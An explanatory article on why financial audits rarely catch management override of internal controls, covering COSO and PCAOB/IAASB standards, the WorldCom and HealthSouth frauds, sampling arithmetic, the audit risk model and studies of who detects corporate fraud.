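# Management override of internal controls: why audits rarely catch it, and what that means for attesting AI companies' model-access restrictions

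## What management override is and how auditing standards treat it

Management override occurs when executives use their authority to bypass controls that bind everyone else in an organisation. Suppose a company requires two employees to each check the invoice and approve it before any payment above $50,000 goes out. The chief executive wants to send $400,000 to a firm that has done no work, and tells both employees to sign. They sign, and the payment goes out with both required approvals on file. Auditors have to plan for this possibility in every company they examine, including those with controls that look excellent and managers they have trusted for years.

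### Internal control and the two kinds of audit

The two-approval rule is an internal control, meaning a process or rule an organisation uses to keep its records, assets and conduct in order. Many companies organise their controls around *Internal Control—Integrated Framework*, published by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). In the framework, internal control covers what boards, managers and staff do to give an organisation reasonable assurance of meeting its objectives in operations, reporting and legal compliance. This extends well beyond bookkeeping, so a rule about who at an AI company may copy a model is an internal control, just as a rule about who may approve a payment is.

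Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence. According to COSO, the phrase means that error, bad judgment, outside events, collusion and override can defeat any internal control system, not that such systems fail often. COSO is blunter about override, warning that if management can override controls, "the entire system may fail".

In an audit of financial statements, independent accountants examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or falsehoods large enough to matter to the people who rely on them. They aim for a level of confidence called reasonable assurance. Auditors of larger US public companies also give a second opinion, on the company's internal control over financial reporting. They do this work under *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which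 sets the standards for audits of US public companies. The auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are deficiencies serious enough to leave a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement. A single material weakness rules out a favourable opinion on internal control.

The two opinions can differ, because a company with a material weakness in its controls may still publish accurate accounts if nobody exploits the weakness that year. The opinion on controls applies to a single date, the year-end. Auditors nevertheless do the two jobs together, and good results on controls ordinarily let them do less work on the accounts.

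The PCAOB's *AS 2301* describes two types of procedure for collecting audit evidence. A test of controls checks whether a control is well designed and worked as designed over a period. For the payment rule, the auditor could ask the approvers what they do, watch them do it, inspect a sample of past payments for both approvals, or repeat the invoice check independently. The PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from the weakest evidence to the strongest, and does not accept asking alone as sufficient. A substantive procedure examines the recorded items themselves. For the $400,000 payment, the auditor would examine the contract and the bank record, and perhaps contact the supplier, to try to establish whether anybody did any work for the money. Neither type of evidence can replace the other. For instance, the auditor cannot conclude that the controls were effective just because substantive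 procedures found no misstatement.

### Override, accident, collusion and authorised exceptions

COSO defines management override as managers setting aside prescribed policies or procedures for an illegitimate purpose, either to gain personally or to make the organisation's finances or compliance look better than they are. Most of the motives COSO lists come from ordinary business pressures, such as wanting to cover an unexpected loss of market share, reach the earnings figure that triggers a bonus, raise the company's value before a share sale, or appear to comply with a loan agreement. COSO also lists hiding a failure to meet legal requirements. Top executives can override controls, and so can the head of a division within that division.

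Controls also fail without anyone intending it. COSO's examples are a supervisor who forgets to pursue an exception, temporary staff who perform a check wrongly while a colleague is on holiday, and software changes that go live before users have been trained. An approver who signs an invoice without reading it because forty others are waiting makes the same kind of mistake. Nobody has a reason to hide such a lapse, and it will probably recur under the same conditions, so a routine sample has a fair chance of catching it. By contrast, an executive who overrides a control chooses when to do it and usually wants to conceal it.

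Collusion is two or more people acting together to defeat a control that relies on their independence. The two approvers might agree to pass a false invoice and split the proceeds without the chief executive knowing. COSO lists collusion and override as separate limitations of internal control. Employees who collude need each other's consent, whereas an executive may need only to give an instruction. One scheme can involve both, and the PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, notes that management can direct employees to commit a fraud or solicit their help with it. In the example, the chief executive overrides the control without collusion if the approvers believe the invoice is real, and with collusion if they know it is false and sign anyway.

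Override is hardest to distinguish from an authorised exception, which COSO calls management intervention. In both cases a manager departs from a prescribed control, but an intervention has a legitimate purpose. COSO considers it necessary to allow for interventions because no one can design a process that anticipates every risk and condition. Suppose one approver is in hospital and a supplier will halt a delivery unless it is paid tonight. The chief executive approves the payment in the approver's place under a written emergency policy, records the reason and informs the finance team. According to COSO, interventions are generally overt and either subject to policies or disclosed to the appropriate people, while those who override controls usually leave no record and intend to cover up what they did.

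A senior person who sets a control aside may be acting properly or fraudulently, depending on their purpose. An auditor cannot observe purpose, but can check whether a record exists and whether the reason in it holds up. Under COSO's definition, a documented exception with an invented reason would still be override, so a tidy exceptions log is helpful evidence but cannot prove that the exceptions were proper.

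### Override as a risk in every audit

Outside the United States, most auditors follow the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which are used in more than 130 jurisdictions. Its fraud standard is ISA 240, currently *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025). The central rule, in paragraph 40, is that auditors must treat the risks of management override as risks of material misstatement due to fraud at the level of the financial statements as a whole, "irrespective of the auditor's assessment" of those risks. They must also determine whether the risks affect particular claims within the accounts. In the IAASB's example, a bonus scheme tied to profit gives managers a motive to leave out expenses, so the auditor has to look harder at whether the recorded expenses are complete.

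Paragraph 47 applies the same principle to audit procedures. The auditor must perform a fixed set of procedures on journal entries, accounting estimates and unusual transactions, regardless of how likely they think override is, and then decide whether the identified risks require further procedures.

The PCAOB's standards have much the same effect. Under *AS 2110*, auditors should include management override among the fraud risks they identify, and every fraud risk is a significant risk, one that needs special attention. For each significant risk, auditors should perform substantive procedures that respond specifically to it, however good the controls appear. The PCAOB also says that areas more susceptible to override ordinarily call for more substantive evidence.

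The rule on override is stricter than the one on revenue. Both boards also tell auditors to presume a risk of fraud in how a company records its revenue, but an auditor who concludes that the presumption does not fit a particular company can set it aside and document the reasons. Neither board allows this for override. The IAASB holds that the risk of override is "present in all entities", though it accepts that the level varies between them. In some small companies, for example, one person dominates management. Requiring that person's authorisation can make up for weak controls elsewhere and reduce fraud by employees, but the same dominance makes it easier for that person to override controls.

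The stated reason for the flat rule is that override is unpredictable. Paragraph 40 of ISA 240 opens with "the unpredictable way in which management is able to override controls". In paragraph .57 of AS 2401, the PCAOB writes that override can by its nature occur in unpredictable ways and that the auditor should "accordingly" perform the specific procedures. Neither board explains much further, but the argument can be reconstructed. Auditors normally estimate a risk and then decide how much work it requires. To rate override as unlikely, an auditor would have to know which method an executive might use and have grounds to think that some control blocks it. Executives can choose among many methods, some of which override controls that the auditor has just tested and found sound, so the auditor would have little basis for a low estimate.

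The rule applies whether or not the auditor suspects management. The PCAOB tells audit team members to set aside any prior belief that management is honest when they discuss how fraud might happen. In AS 2401, it also tells auditors not to assume that managers are either honest or dishonest. A chief executive with a spotless record gets the same procedures as one with a bad reputation, although the bad reputation may well lead the auditor to add more.

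An audit of internal control does not rule out override either. Under AS 2201, the auditor should evaluate whether the company's controls address the risk of management overriding its other controls. Examples include controls over late or unusual journal entries and related-party dealings and, in a smaller company, closer oversight by the audit committee, the board members responsible for overseeing financial reporting. An auditor can find all of these effective, but the PCAOB's model report still includes a warning that internal control "may not prevent or detect misstatements" because of its inherent limitations, which the warning does not name. *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the US profession's own body, is more explicit and names collusion and improper management override as ways to circumvent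 the controls.

### How much harder detection is

The IAASB's ISA 240 and the PCAOB's AS 2401 warn that auditors may miss fraud, but neither claims that auditors cannot catch executives who commit it, and neither quantifies the risk. ISA 240 states that auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error (paragraph 9). The risk is higher again for fraud by management than for fraud by employees, because managers are often in a position to manipulate accounting records, present false information, or override the controls that would stop an employee from doing the same (paragraph 11). AS 2401 states that absolute assurance is unattainable and that even a properly planned and performed audit may miss a material misstatement resulting from fraud (paragraph .12).

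The boards' reasons concern the quality of the evidence. Someone who commits fraud may forge documents, leave transactions out of the books or lie in answer to questions, and the PCAOB notes that auditors rarely authenticate documents and have no special training in doing so. Collusion makes detection harder because several people can tell the auditor the same false story or produce false evidence that the controls were working, which the auditor may find persuasive. According to the IAASB, the chance of detection depends on the perpetrator's skill, the frequency and extent of the manipulation, the degree of collusion, the size of the individual amounts, and the seniority of the people involved. An executive who is unskilled or manipulates large amounts may well be caught. Under paragraph 10 of the IAASB's standard, the limitations of an audit do not justify settling for less than persuasive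 evidence.

### How the standards developed

The current American rules date from October 2002, when the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 99 (SAS 99), about ten months after Enron's bankruptcy and three after WorldCom's. Congress created the PCAOB the same year, and the board adopted the AICPA's text for audits of public companies. AS 2401 still carries the AICPA's 2002 copyright line. The reference to unpredictable ways of overriding controls predates the PCAOB's 2010 amendments. Those amendments deleted a sentence stating that, because of override, tests of controls alone were unlikely to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion enough. Auditors must still perform substantive procedures, however strong the controls seem.

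The IAASB published its revision of ISA 240 in July 2025. In an accompanying fact sheet, it cited several high-profile corporate failures that had increased public scrutiny of what auditors do about fraud. The previous version of the standard already treated override as a fraud risk in every audit. The revision strengthens the procedures for responding to override, describes the auditor's duties separately from the limits of an audit, and removes wording that the IAASB thought could undermine scepticism. It applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so it will first apply to the 2027 accounts of companies that report by calendar year.

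## How executives override controls, and why tests of those controls still pass

An auditor who tests the two-approval rule looks for payments that lack an approval. An executive who wants to make a false payment, or report a false profit, can usually arrange the approvals or keep the item out of the process that requires them. The PCAOB notes that fraudulent reporting often involves overriding controls that "otherwise may appear to be operating effectively".

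The main methods are well known from past cases. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviewed 227 of its financial reporting investigations that led to enforcement actions between July 1997 and July 2002. It had charged at least one senior manager in 157 of them, and those charged included 111 chief executives and 105 chief financial officers. Improper accounting for revenue featured in 126 investigations, improper accounting for expenses in 101, and undisclosed dealings with related parties in 23, with some investigations counted more than once. These figures cover only conduct that the SEC discovered and pursued, so they are better evidence of which methods executives use than of how common each one is.

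### Routes around a control

The simplest way for an executive to override a control is to give an order. In many companies, a junior accountant prepares a journal entry (a record that changes balances in the accounts) and a more senior one approves it. If the finance chief tells both of them to process a false entry, an auditor who later tests the control will find that an authorised person prepared the entry and another approved it. The record won't show whether the reviewer checked the entry or just followed the order.

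Executives can also falsify the accounts after the ordinary process has ended. Sales and purchases normally enter the accounts through systems that match orders, deliveries and invoices. After the quarter closes, head office makes further adjustments by hand, called top-side entries, often for legitimate reasons such as cancelling out sales between two subsidiaries. A false top-side entry needs no invoice, so an auditor could check every invoice of the year and find nothing wrong. The board of WorldCom, a US telecommunications company, appointed three new directors as a special committee to investigate its accounts. Their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) identified $958 million of improper revenue, most of it from entries that staff posted well after the quarter had ended.

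Executives can also keep each item small. Auditors often examine every item above a chosen size and only a sample of the rest. Companies, too, apply some controls only above a set amount. The chief executive in the two-approval example could split the $400,000 into nine invoices of about $44,400, each below the rule's $50,000 threshold. An auditor testing that rule would sample payments above $50,000 and find both approvals on every one.

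Biased estimates may not require any false documents. Companies record an accrual for bills they expect but have not yet paid, and the right amount is a matter of judgment. An auditor testing the control over accruals would find that staff calculated a figure, a manager reviewed it and the finance chief approved it. If the finance chief wants the figure lower, that approval is no protection. In 1999 and 2000, WorldCom cut its reported costs by about $3.3 billion by improperly releasing accruals, which means declaring that it no longer needed the money it had set aside. In some cases nobody had analysed whether there was any excess to release.

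Executives can also arrange a deal with a related party, a person or firm with ties to the company or its leaders. The contract may be genuine and fully approved even though the price favours the insider. An auditor testing the approvals would see a signed contract and matching payments, which may not show who benefits. In 2001 Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's chief executive, agreed to lease a company jet to the chairman of the board committee that set executives' pay. According to Beresford and colleagues, the rate was below market, and neither the board nor the public knew about the lease.

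If auditors ask for a record that would expose the fraud, executives can have it altered. After the third quarter of 2001, WorldCom's finance staff prepared a special version of the monthly revenue report for Arthur Andersen, the company's auditor. They took $211 million of the $299 million in a schedule of head-office revenue items and spread it across sales regions and earlier months, so that September no longer showed a spike. The executive who gave Andersen the report later said she thought the changes were justified, but two of the employees who made them said the purpose was to reduce the chance of questions. An auditor testing whether managers reviewed monthly revenue would have seen a plausible report, and only a comparison with the underlying ledger would have exposed the changes.

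### WorldCom's capitalised line costs

WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data, including fees for using other companies' networks. Accounting rules required the company to record these costs as expenses immediately. Managers and analysts watched the ratio of line costs to revenue. WorldCom reported it at about 42% quarter after quarter, when the true figure typically exceeded 50%. By the end of 2000, executives had used up the large accruals that had helped them hide the difference. They then began to capitalise line costs, which meant recording them as assets and spreading the cost over several years. Each dollar they moved added a dollar to that quarter's pre-tax profit.

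WorldCom's policy prohibited this. When a manager suggested something similar in July 2000, the controller, David Myers, and the director of general accounting, Buford Yates, rejected the idea because they found no support for it in accounting guidelines. On 17 April 2001, operating managers reported that they could not cut costs enough to reach the first-quarter target. Nine days later WorldCom announced a ratio of 42%, after capitalising $544 million.

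Beresford and colleagues concluded that the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, appeared to have made the decision, with at least the cooperation of Myers and Yates. They could not interview any of the three. Sullivan said after the discovery that Ebbers had known, but the committee had no direct evidence of this.

On 20 April 2001, a director in General Accounting passed the order to a manager, giving her a single page of amounts and account numbers and telling her to reduce line costs in the ledger by $771 million. This included the $544 million. The rest came from releasing an accrual, and the committee knew of no justification for the release. The manager had no concerns at the time. She often posted entries of $500 million to $1 billion without detailed support. Her colleague Betty Vinson posted most of the later entries.

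| Quarter | Line costs capitalised | When and by whom |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2001 | $544 million | 20–24 April 2001, a General Accounting manager |
| Second, 2001 | $560 million | 17 July 2001, Vinson |
| Third, 2001 | $743 million | 19 October 2001, General Accounting staff |
| Fourth, 2001 | $841 million | 23 January 2002, Vinson |
| First, 2002 | $818 million | 12 and 17 April 2002, Vinson |

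The five amounts add up to $3.506 billion, and staff posted each one after its quarter had ended. (A later chapter of the committee's report lists the third-quarter entry as $797,725,000, but the $742,725,000 in its account of the posting fits the totals.) Without these entries, WorldCom would have reported a pre-tax loss in three of the five quarters.

Two other groups, one that kept the inventory of assets and one that reported capital spending, had to adjust their records to match the false assets. Myers passed on the third-quarter figure on a Post-it note. By the fourth quarter some employees were refusing to take part. One told his supervisor no in writing, so the supervisor did the work himself. In April 2002 a director in General Accounting refused to ask his staff to make the entry, and the director of Property Accounting refused as well. Vinson posted it two weeks later. None of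 these refusals stopped an entry, because the executives always found someone else to make it.

As a control over capital spending, WorldCom normally required projects to have an Authorization for Expenditure. Andersen reviewed the approval process and checked a small sample of projects. The capitalised line costs had no authorisation because staff had entered them directly in the general ledger, the company's main accounting record. One employee recalled Myers saying that this was why Andersen had not audited them. Andersen could have inspected every authorisation without finding any of the false entries.

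In August 2001 Andersen sent WorldCom a plan that included reviewing the account for unfinished construction, which held the false assets. Within days the director of Property Accounting moved the first-quarter amount out of that account and recorded it as ten fibre-optic assets of exactly $54.4 million each. A member of the department moved the second-quarter amount in September. Beresford and colleagues thought the timing clearly suggested an attempt to keep Andersen from finding the entries.

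WorldCom's controls were weak, and those over journal entries would have failed a proper test. The committee found hundreds of huge journal entries supported by nothing more than a note or an instruction, and could not understand how Andersen had missed them. At a meeting in June 2001, Andersen identified improper capitalisation and top-side entries as significant risks, but judged them unlikely and left its audit plan unchanged. It was also reassured by seeing no unusual movements in the accounts, although the false entries served to prevent such movements. Andersen's staff refused to speak to the committee, which saw only some of the firm's documents, so the committee's explanation of why the auditors missed the fraud is partly inference.

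WorldCom's internal auditors came close to finding the entries in late 2001. They received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion of capital spending, about a third of the company's total for three quarters, to "Corporate". One auditor asked what the projects were, but the committee could not establish what answer he received. Someone then revised the chart, and the final audit report showed $174 million, which excluded line costs according to a footnote.

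In May 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, brought forward a follow-up audit and widened it to cover some of the accounting. On 29 May the director responsible for capital reporting told her team that part of a discrepancy came from "prepaid capacity" entries of about $800 million a quarter, which he said he did not understand. Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit, but she continued. Gene Morse, a manager on her team, got access to the computerised journal entries and quickly found a prepaid capacity entry for the first quarter of 2002. He said the entries were easy to find because they were so large and in round amounts.

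On 17 June Cooper and a colleague asked Vinson what the entry was for. She did not know, and referred them to Yates and Myers. Yates said he had no idea what prepaid capacity was. Myers admitted he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any. KPMG, which had recently replaced Andersen as auditor, rejected Sullivan's defence of the accounting. On 25 June WorldCom announced it would restate its accounts.

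The internal auditors succeeded by searching the ledger and then asking why a particular entry had been made. Another employee noticed that WorldCom's internal and published figures for line costs did not match, searched the ledger, and found the same kind of entries within about ten minutes. Andersen had repeatedly asked for access to the ledger, but it accepted WorldCom's refusals and apparently never told the board's audit committee about them.

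### HealthSouth's small entries

WorldCom's executives relied on a few enormous entries, while accounting staff at HealthSouth, an Alabama company that ran rehabilitation, surgery and diagnostic centres, made thousands of small ones. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* of Richard Scrushy, the founder and chief executive, alleges about $2.74 billion of fictitious income from 1996 to 2002, peaking at $700 million in 1997. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* puts the overstatement at at least $1.4 billion since 1999, which agrees with the indictment's yearly figures for that period.

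A federal jury later acquitted Scrushy of all 36 criminal counts, so prosecutors never proved that the orders came from the chief executive. The false entries themselves are much less in doubt. All five people who had served as HealthSouth's chief financial officer pleaded guilty to federal offences, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth* (2004), and all five said that Scrushy had directed the falsification. Scrushy later settled a civil case, with a judgment of $81 million according to the SEC's *Richard M. Scrushy*.

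The Department of Justice's *Five HealthSouth Officers Charged with Conspiracy to Commit Wire and Securities Fraud* (2003) describes how senior HealthSouth officers compared the true results with the earnings Wall Street expected and told accounting staff to make up the difference. The staff held what they called "family" meetings to decide how to fill this "hole", and referred to the false postings as "dirt". All five officers charged in that announcement agreed to plead guilty.

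Many of the entries altered an estimate. Healthcare companies bill insurers for more than they expect to collect, then subtract the expected shortfall, known as the contractual adjustment, from revenue. According to the SEC's *HealthSouth Corporation and Richard M. Scrushy*, staff raised earnings by lowering this adjustment or reducing expenses, then increased assets or lowered liabilities to balance the books. The indictment lists more than $1 billion of fictitious assets under the label "AP SUMMARY", more than $740 million of goodwill (the amount a company pays for another business above the value of its assets) and about $370 million in cash.

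The false entries that covered HealthSouth's first shortfall were small. In the second quarter of 1996, the company was about to miss expectations by a cent a share, or about $7.5 million. About 1,500 false entries filled the gap, according to 2015 conference slides published by the Health Care Compliance Association. They averaged about $5,000 each, in a company that later reported billions of dollars in annual revenue. An auditor who examined only items well above $5,000 would have passed over most of them.

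The small amounts fit with other evidence that staff tried to hide the fraud from the auditors. *Former HealthSouth CFO Settles with SEC* (2006) reports that the SEC accused William Owens, one of the finance chiefs, of directing entries designed to avoid detection by the auditors. Staff spread false entries over more than 1,000 facilities. According to the Department of Justice, they made few if any at facilities in states that required separate audits, and avoided certain accounts at facilities that the company ran in partnership with physicians.

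They also prepared in case an auditor selected a false item anyway. The Department of Justice alleged that staff fabricated supporting documents and changed account codes to deceive auditors. When auditors or buyers asked for a particular unit's records, senior officers had staff produce versions without the false entries. An auditor testing HealthSouth's controls over equipment purchases would therefore mostly have seen real purchases with real invoices, and a false purchase might also have had an invoice.

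### What a clean sample can support

Auditors usually test a control on a sample. Suppose a company approved 40,000 payments last year, and an auditor picks 60 at random and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If a fraction *p* of all the approvals were faulty, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be about (1 − *p*)^60. The auditor wants to know how high *p* could be before such a clean result became implausible, which by convention means a chance of 5% or less:

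(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 4.9% of approvals are faulty. Among 40,000 approvals, more than 1,900 could still be faulty.

Sampling may be good enough for finding careless mistakes, which tend to recur, but an executive may need to override a control only once. If one of 40,000 approvals is an override, a random sample of 60 has a 0.15% chance of including it. With ten overrides, the chance of including at least one is only about 1.5%. To have a 95% chance of including a single override, the auditor would have to examine 38,000 approvals.

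Even then, the auditor might not recognise it. If two employees approved a false payment because the chief executive told them to, the auditor will see two genuine approvals and count the payment as a success. And if the override never enters the records from which the auditor draws the sample, the probability of finding it is zero at any sample size. WorldCom's false assets were missing in this way from the expenditure authorisations. The chance of detection is the product of three probabilities:

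P(detected) = P(in the records) × P(selected, if in the records) × P(recognised, if selected)

A larger sample improves only the middle term. If either of the others is zero, examining every record will not help.

Auditors can target particular entries instead of sampling at random, but the best method depends on what the executive has done. Sorting the ledger by size would have exposed WorldCom's false entries almost immediately, but it would have missed entries of $5,000 at HealthSouth. A random sample might have done a little better there. For example, if 1,500 of a million entries were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 8.6% of the time. The auditor would then have to recognize the fraud despite any supporting documents the staff had prepared.

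### When management supplies the evidence

The sampling calculation depends on the records meaning what they appear to mean. An approval is supposed to show that a second person considered a transaction and thought it proper. At WorldCom, many accountants, some professionally qualified, told Beresford and colleagues that they saw their job as simply entering numbers. Some employees who learned about the capitalised costs assumed that Sullivan, who had won a finance magazine's award for excellence, must have found a legitimate justification. Others feared losing their jobs. Such an employee could have truthfully told an auditor that they had approved an entry.

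Executives can also forge evidence. The PCAOB cites altered shipping documents, forged signatures and falsified electronic approvals as examples. It also mentions side agreements, in which a company and its customer privately change the terms of a contract, so the auditor may hold an authentic contract that no longer describes the deal.

Management usually knows what the auditor plans to test, because staff have to produce the records. When Andersen sent WorldCom its planned procedures in August 2001, the vice president of financial reporting forwarded them to Myers and the director of Property Accounting before agreeing to them. She told them that if they had problems with any of the requests, the company would need to get the auditors to adjust. During the same period, executives signed quarterly letters assuring Andersen that it had received all financial records, while the company refused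 to give Andersen access to the computerised ledger.

Sometimes an honest employee bypasses the chain of command and tells the auditors about an override. In October 2000 WorldCom's British staff told Andersen's London team that American management had ordered them to release $33.6 million of accruals, and that they had no documents to support it. The London auditors told their American colleagues, who raised it with WorldCom's senior management, the people who had given the order, and apparently accepted their explanation. Myers reprimanded the employee responsible for the disclosure.

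Collusion weakens the auditor's usual safeguard of asking several people the same question. Suppose that each of three employees has a one in ten chance of giving a false answer. If they act independently, the chance that all three do so is one in 1,000. But if there is a one in ten chance that their boss has told them all to lie, and they all follow instructions, the chance of three false answers is one in ten, and the third answer adds almost nothing to the first. According to the PCAOB, outsiders can collude too, for example when a customer working with management sends the auditor a false confirmation.

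### The audit risk model

Auditors have a formula that relates their tests of controls to the rest of their work:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a favourable opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement would arise without any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent it or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's substantive procedures, which examine the recorded items, also miss it. Auditors often give these risks ratings such as "high" and "low", but numbers make the logic easier to follow.

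Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5% and sets inherent risk at 100%, the worst case. Tests of controls go well, so the auditor puts control risk at 20%. The substantive procedures can then have a detection risk of 25%, because 1 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the controls were worthless, control risk would be 100% and the auditor could accept a detection risk of only 5%. Good results on controls therefore let the auditor do much less substantive work.

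The control risk of 20% has little basis for override. The auditor estimated it by testing how the controls worked on ordinary transactions, so it may be accurate for clerical errors. But when an executive can order people to ignore a control, or post an entry that bypasses it, the control risk is close to 100%. If the auditor has planned for a detection risk of 25%, the audit risk for override is also about 25%, five times what the auditor intended.

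Andersen's approach at WorldCom had this weakness. It told the company that it would rely mostly on the company's own processes and controls rather than on detailed checks of account balances. Beresford and colleagues recount that in October 1999 the SEC's chief accountant had warned a panel on audit effectiveness that auditors were drawing much of their assurance from internal controls, although the managers responsible for those controls were the same group that committed the frauds. Many other firms used similar methods, and the committee criticised both the approach and the way Andersen had applied it.

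Setting control risk at 100% corrects only part of the problem. Multiplying the risks works best when control failures and audit failures have separate causes. A tired clerk who enters the wrong amount does nothing to stop the auditor from finding the mistake. An executive who overrides a control may also alter the report, brief the staff and decide which records the auditor receives, so control risk and detection risk rise together. The PCAOB and the IAASB both warn that procedures that detect error well may not work for fraud. If substantive procedures miss 5% of ordinary errors but 60% of concealed overrides, the audit risk for override is 60% even when the auditor does not rely on controls. Doing more of the same work would lower that figure only slightly if the evidence still came through the executive. The auditor would need evidence that the executive cannot filter, such as direct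 access to the ledger or a reply straight from the bank.

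## How often audits detect fraud by executives

None of the main studies of fraud detection isolates management override. Researchers have counted frauds by staff of every rank, accounting frauds that the SEC pursued, and alleged frauds that led to shareholder lawsuits. External auditors seldom exposed these frauds first. But the samples cannot include frauds that the prospect of an audit deterred, and they probably miss many that auditors stopped before companies published their accounts.

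### Who finds fraud first

The largest recent sample comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Examiners described the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Each case had to involve someone defrauding the organisation they worked for, and the investigation had to be complete. Of 10,276 responses, ACFE could use 2,402, from 143 countries and territories.

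Tips uncovered 43% of these frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. External auditors uncovered 2%, although 83% of the victims had external audits of their financial statements. Excluding the unaudited victims would raise the external auditors' share only to about 2.4%.

Still, the 2% figure is a poor measure of how well financial audits work, because most of the frauds were thefts too small for an auditor to look for. Theft or misuse of assets occurred in 90% of cases, and the median loss across the sample was $104,000. Among victims with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, the median was $145,000, or less than 0.015% of revenue. Such a loss might well be material in an organisation with fewer than 100 employees, but only 51% of organisations that small had an external audit. Financial statement fraud, which audits are supposed to catch, occurred in 6% of cases, with a median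 misstatement of $1 million.

External auditors tended to find the larger frauds. The median loss in the cases they detected was more than $330,000, about three times the median for the sample. The survey may also understate the share of frauds they detect, because only 2% of respondents were external auditors, compared with 22% who were internal auditors. A fraud that an audit firm found and settled quietly with the client was therefore unlikely to be included.

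*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies, including WorldCom and HealthSouth. Dyck, Morse and Zingales started with 2,171 shareholder class actions from 1996 to 2004. They reasoned that lawyers sue after almost any sharp fall in a share price, so the lawsuits would miss few important frauds that became public. They kept only US companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed cases that courts had dismissed, that had settled for under $3 million, or that otherwise looked weak.

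For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to identify who first brought the fraud to light, which was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. At Enron, for example, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually associated with the case. They credited short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, if bets against the company had risen unusually high before the fraud was revealed.

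In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the fraud. The other 152 came to light as follows:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% |
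| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

An older working paper by Dyck and colleagues put the auditors' share at 14%. Auditors did no better on the bigger frauds, unlike in ACFE's sample. Their share fell from 10.5% to 7.4% when the researchers weighted the cases by fines and settlements.

Some of these cases were outside the scope of a financial audit. A later paper, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), reports that 35% of them concerned a failure to disclose some other legal violation. For instance, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not revealing that much of its revenue depended on a price-fixing arrangement with its rival Christie's. Excluding such cases leaves about 140. Even if these included all 16 that auditors exposed, the auditors' share would be only about 11%.

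The auditors' record improved sharply during the period. They exposed 7 of the 114 frauds (6%) that ended before July 2002 and 9 of the 38 (24%) that ended afterwards. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that month in response to the accounting scandals. Dyck and colleagues could not separate the possible causes of the improvement, which included greater legal liability, new duties to evaluate controls, and the Act's requirement that independent directors choose the auditor. The nine later cases are a small sample, and they date from the years just after the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed. But the increase suggests that the 10.5% average understates what auditors can achieve under stronger incentives.

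Those incentives were weak for most of the period. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light another way. The researchers found no significant evidence that exposing a fraud won auditors more new clients. An audit firm that suspected its client's executives therefore had a commercial reason to resolve the matter privately or not to investigate closely.

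### How often executives are involved

Executives take part in most of the accounting frauds that the SEC pursues. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), a study sponsored by COSO, covers the 347 US public companies that the SEC accused of fraudulent reporting in enforcement releases from 1998 to 2007. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of cases, the chief financial officer in 65%, and at least one of them in 89%, up from 83% in an earlier study covering 1987 to 1997.

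These are allegations, and the SEC chooses which cases to bring with its limited resources. Within two years of the end of the SEC's investigation, about 20% of the chief executives and finance chiefs had been indicted and just over 10% convicted. Still, 89% is high enough to suggest that most large accounting frauds that audits miss involve top executives.

The study's opening findings cover how long the frauds lasted, but not who discovered them. The median was 24 months, long enough to affect two sets of annual accounts, so a typical fraud probably survived at least one audit. Between their last honest accounts and their last fraudulent ones, 26% of the fraud companies changed auditors, compared with 12% of similar companies over the same period. Some executives may have been looking for a more compliant auditor, and some auditors may have left because they were suspicious. An auditor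 who resigned over a suspicion without making it public would not appear in the statistics as having detected anything.

Executives committed a much smaller share of the frauds in ACFE's broader sample, but their frauds cost more and lasted longer:

| Perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
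| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

Seniority probably helps an executive conceal a fraud, but it also gives access to larger sums, and a fraud that goes on longer can grow larger. The figures cannot separate these effects.

ACFE also asked respondents for the main control weakness behind each fraud. They chose "override of existing internal controls" in 19% of cases, but this category is wider than management override. They chose it about as often for frauds by junior employees (20%) as for those by managers (19%) and executives (20%), so it must include staff who got round a control without executive authority. The category may also leave out some management override, because respondents could name only one main weakness. In another 20% of the executive cases they chose poor tone at the top, meaning that leaders set a bad example, and some of those executives may well have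 overridden controls too.

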